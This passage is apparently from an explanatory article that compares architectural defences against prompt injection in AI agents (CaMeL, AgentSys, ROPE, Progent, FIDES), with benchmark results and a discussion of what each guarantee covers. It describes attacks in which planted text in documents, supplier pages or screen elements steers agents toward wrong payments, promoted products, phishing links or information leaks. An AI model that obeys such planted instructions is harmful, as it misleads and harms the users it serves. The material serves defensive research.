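The text fields are the weak point. A supplier could plant an instruction in the warranty description, and the worker might copy that instruction into its answer. The main agent would then read the instruction, and the validator does not check the main agent's own calls.

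*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent reads documents in full and plans freely, but code checks the sensitive values in every call that changes something or sends data out. Before the task starts, a model called the router reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request, and picks a rule for each sensitive value. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the request, in a message from a verified sender whom the user named, or in the user's own records, such as past orders.

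The value must also appear whole in the request, not as part of a longer name. If the request mentions `mychairs.example`, the check still rejects `chairs.example`. How persuasively a page presents an address does not affect the check.

Unlike CaMeL, ROPE lets a document influence which steps the agent takes. A planted sentence could lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier from the buyer's records, but not to pay an account that appears only on a supplier's page.

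### Results on two benchmarks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of those tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which covers shopping, software projects and daily life, require this. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first.

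| Benchmark and model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | None | 63.5% | 30.7% | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% | Li and colleagues |
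| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 49.6% | Ma and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% | Ma and colleagues |

CaMeL did much better in its designers' own tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the designers' result with OpenAI's o3 model, in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference between the o3 and GPT-4o-mini results, since GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data.

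CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any of the models tested, so a weak planner does not explain the result. No attacks succeeded either, but that is not evidence in CaMeL's favour, because an agent that never finishes a task is trivially safe. The comparison did put CaMeL at a disadvantage, however. Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, and they told agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which CaMeL relies on when it can't trust a value. The groups behind AgentDyn, AgentSys and ROPE also share members, and their systems compete with CaMeL.

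The models in the table are much less capable than current ones. Li and colleagues deliberately focused on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack text. Current models would likely complete more tasks, but it is less certain how much each design would lower their completion rates.

### Which guarantees come from code

Willison argues that in application security, a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. So it matters whether few attacks succeed because the design prevents them, or only because the particular attacks tested happened to fail.

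| System | Enforced by code | Only measured |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No call runs unless it is in the program, and values must satisfy the policy | Whether the program suits the task and the quarantined model's answers are true |
| AgentSys | Raw output from tools stays out of the main agent's context | Whether the main agent obeys text in a returned field, and whether the validator stops harmful calls |
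| ROPE | A value with a rule about its origin must appear in an accepted source | Whether the router picks a suitable rule, and whether text without such a rule is harmless |

AgentSys's 0.8% attack success rate is therefore a measured result, and it rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks when an automated attacker revised the planted text. Most of the protection comes from keeping outside text away from the main agent, which alone reduced the rate of successful attacks from 30.7% to 2.2%.

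ROPE's proof depends on three assumptions: the platform correctly records who sent each message, the user's records contain no values from an attacker, and the list of sensitive values is complete. The router's choices can also weaken the protection. With a cheaper model as the router, 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks.

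Narisetty and colleagues argue that even designs enforced by code need testing against attackers who adapt, because earlier defences had looked strong only against fixed text. They ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and text written specifically to get past it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one handwritten attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, also used revised text and found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, though it reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

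### When the document has to give instructions

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the directions on a form, a list of changes in a colleague's email, or a request for a code on a checkout page. CaMeL's planner can't write these steps in advance if they appear only in the document, which is the main reason CaMeL fails on AgentDyn.

One reply is that fewer tasks depend on unseen instructions than it seems. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who include two of CaMeL's designers, applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program with branches for anticipated situations, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of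 each program consisted of fallback steps that never ran.

The design was usable but reduced the agent's performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, it retained 57% of the undefended agent's performance with five attempts at each task and 28% with one. Success depended mostly on the planner, so Foerster and colleagues expect better models to narrow the gap.

An attacker can also exploit the branches by placing a misleading element on the screen, which can make the reading model return false information and send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking the reading model's output, and their attacks got past both. The attacker can still only select among steps the planner wrote, but on a computer screen a step may be as vague as "click here". *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking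 each request against an approved map of what a website lets users do. Unlike a list of approved sites, this map can distinguish between two operations on the same site. The proposal leaves open how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from a situation its plan doesn't cover.

ROPE lets the user delegate to a particular person. In one test, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John about a software project. ROPE let the agent carry them out and checked where the sensitive values came from. Two other defences failed this task, one because the steps weren't in its original plan and the other because it had hidden the email's sender and subject from the planner.

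This doesn't work for documents without a verified author. In another test, the user asked the agent to visit an electricity company's website and pay the bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an outsider could have written, so ROPE blocked the payment. When there was no attack, ROPE had blocked something in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of those failures had this cause. Ma and colleagues suggest that companies could sign such documents digitally, or users could give the account number themselves.

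### False content, wrong labels and cost

None of these designs ensures that a document's claims are true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that when the plan is fixed, planted text cannot add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, 23 resembled the chair supplier's sentence, in that the agent recommended a hotel that the planted text promoted. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to someone the user had chosen. Ma and colleagues reply that harm in the agent's answer is outside the scope of any defence that checks tool calls. That is a fair description of ROPE, but it leaves the buyer at risk of ordering the wrong chair.

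Labels protect the agent only if the software assigns them correctly. Most systems trust everything in the user's request, even text that the buyer has copied from the supplier's page. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more calls.

Labels can also miss information that a program reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose a program checks whether a chair is within the buyer's private budget, then opens the supplier's order page if it is and the discount page if not. Neither address contains the budget, but the supplier can tell the result of the check from which page was requested. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that this leak is possible when labels follow data but not the choices made with it. Each choice reveals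 little, but a program that makes many could reveal more.

The extra models cost money because they use more tokens. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the undefended agent used 0.82 million tokens, AgentSys 3.25 million and CaMeL 6.09 million. CaMeL's designers had measured a smaller increase, to a little under three times the usual number. On computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it consults the planner again at every step. CaMeL's designers suggest saving some of the cost by using a smaller model to read documents. Running that model on the user's own machine would also keep the documents from the company that supplies the planner.

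People also have to write and maintain the policies, and users may have to approve actions that the policies don't cover. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both burdens and doesn't describe prompt injection as solved. Too many approval requests would lead users back to clicking through warnings, a habit that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to avoid.

### Compared with turning off external entities

A parser setting only prevents a document from triggering a fetch, while CaMeL prevents it from starting any action. An agent using CaMeL can therefore browse to the supplier's page and read all of it without the planted sentence being able to place an order.

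CaMeL's interpreter controls the calls in its own program but not what happens inside a tool, so an agent built like CaMeL still needs a safe parser for the files it converts.

Developers can usually turn off external entities by changing a setting, but separating planning from reading requires them to rebuild the agent. The rebuilt agent then fails on some tasks people want done. Willison adds that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help end users, who can't add these protections to the products they combine.

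The guarantee also does not cover the content of the answer. The purchasing program only stores the supplier's sentence, but the buyer receives a summary that the sentence has distorted and may well order the chair.
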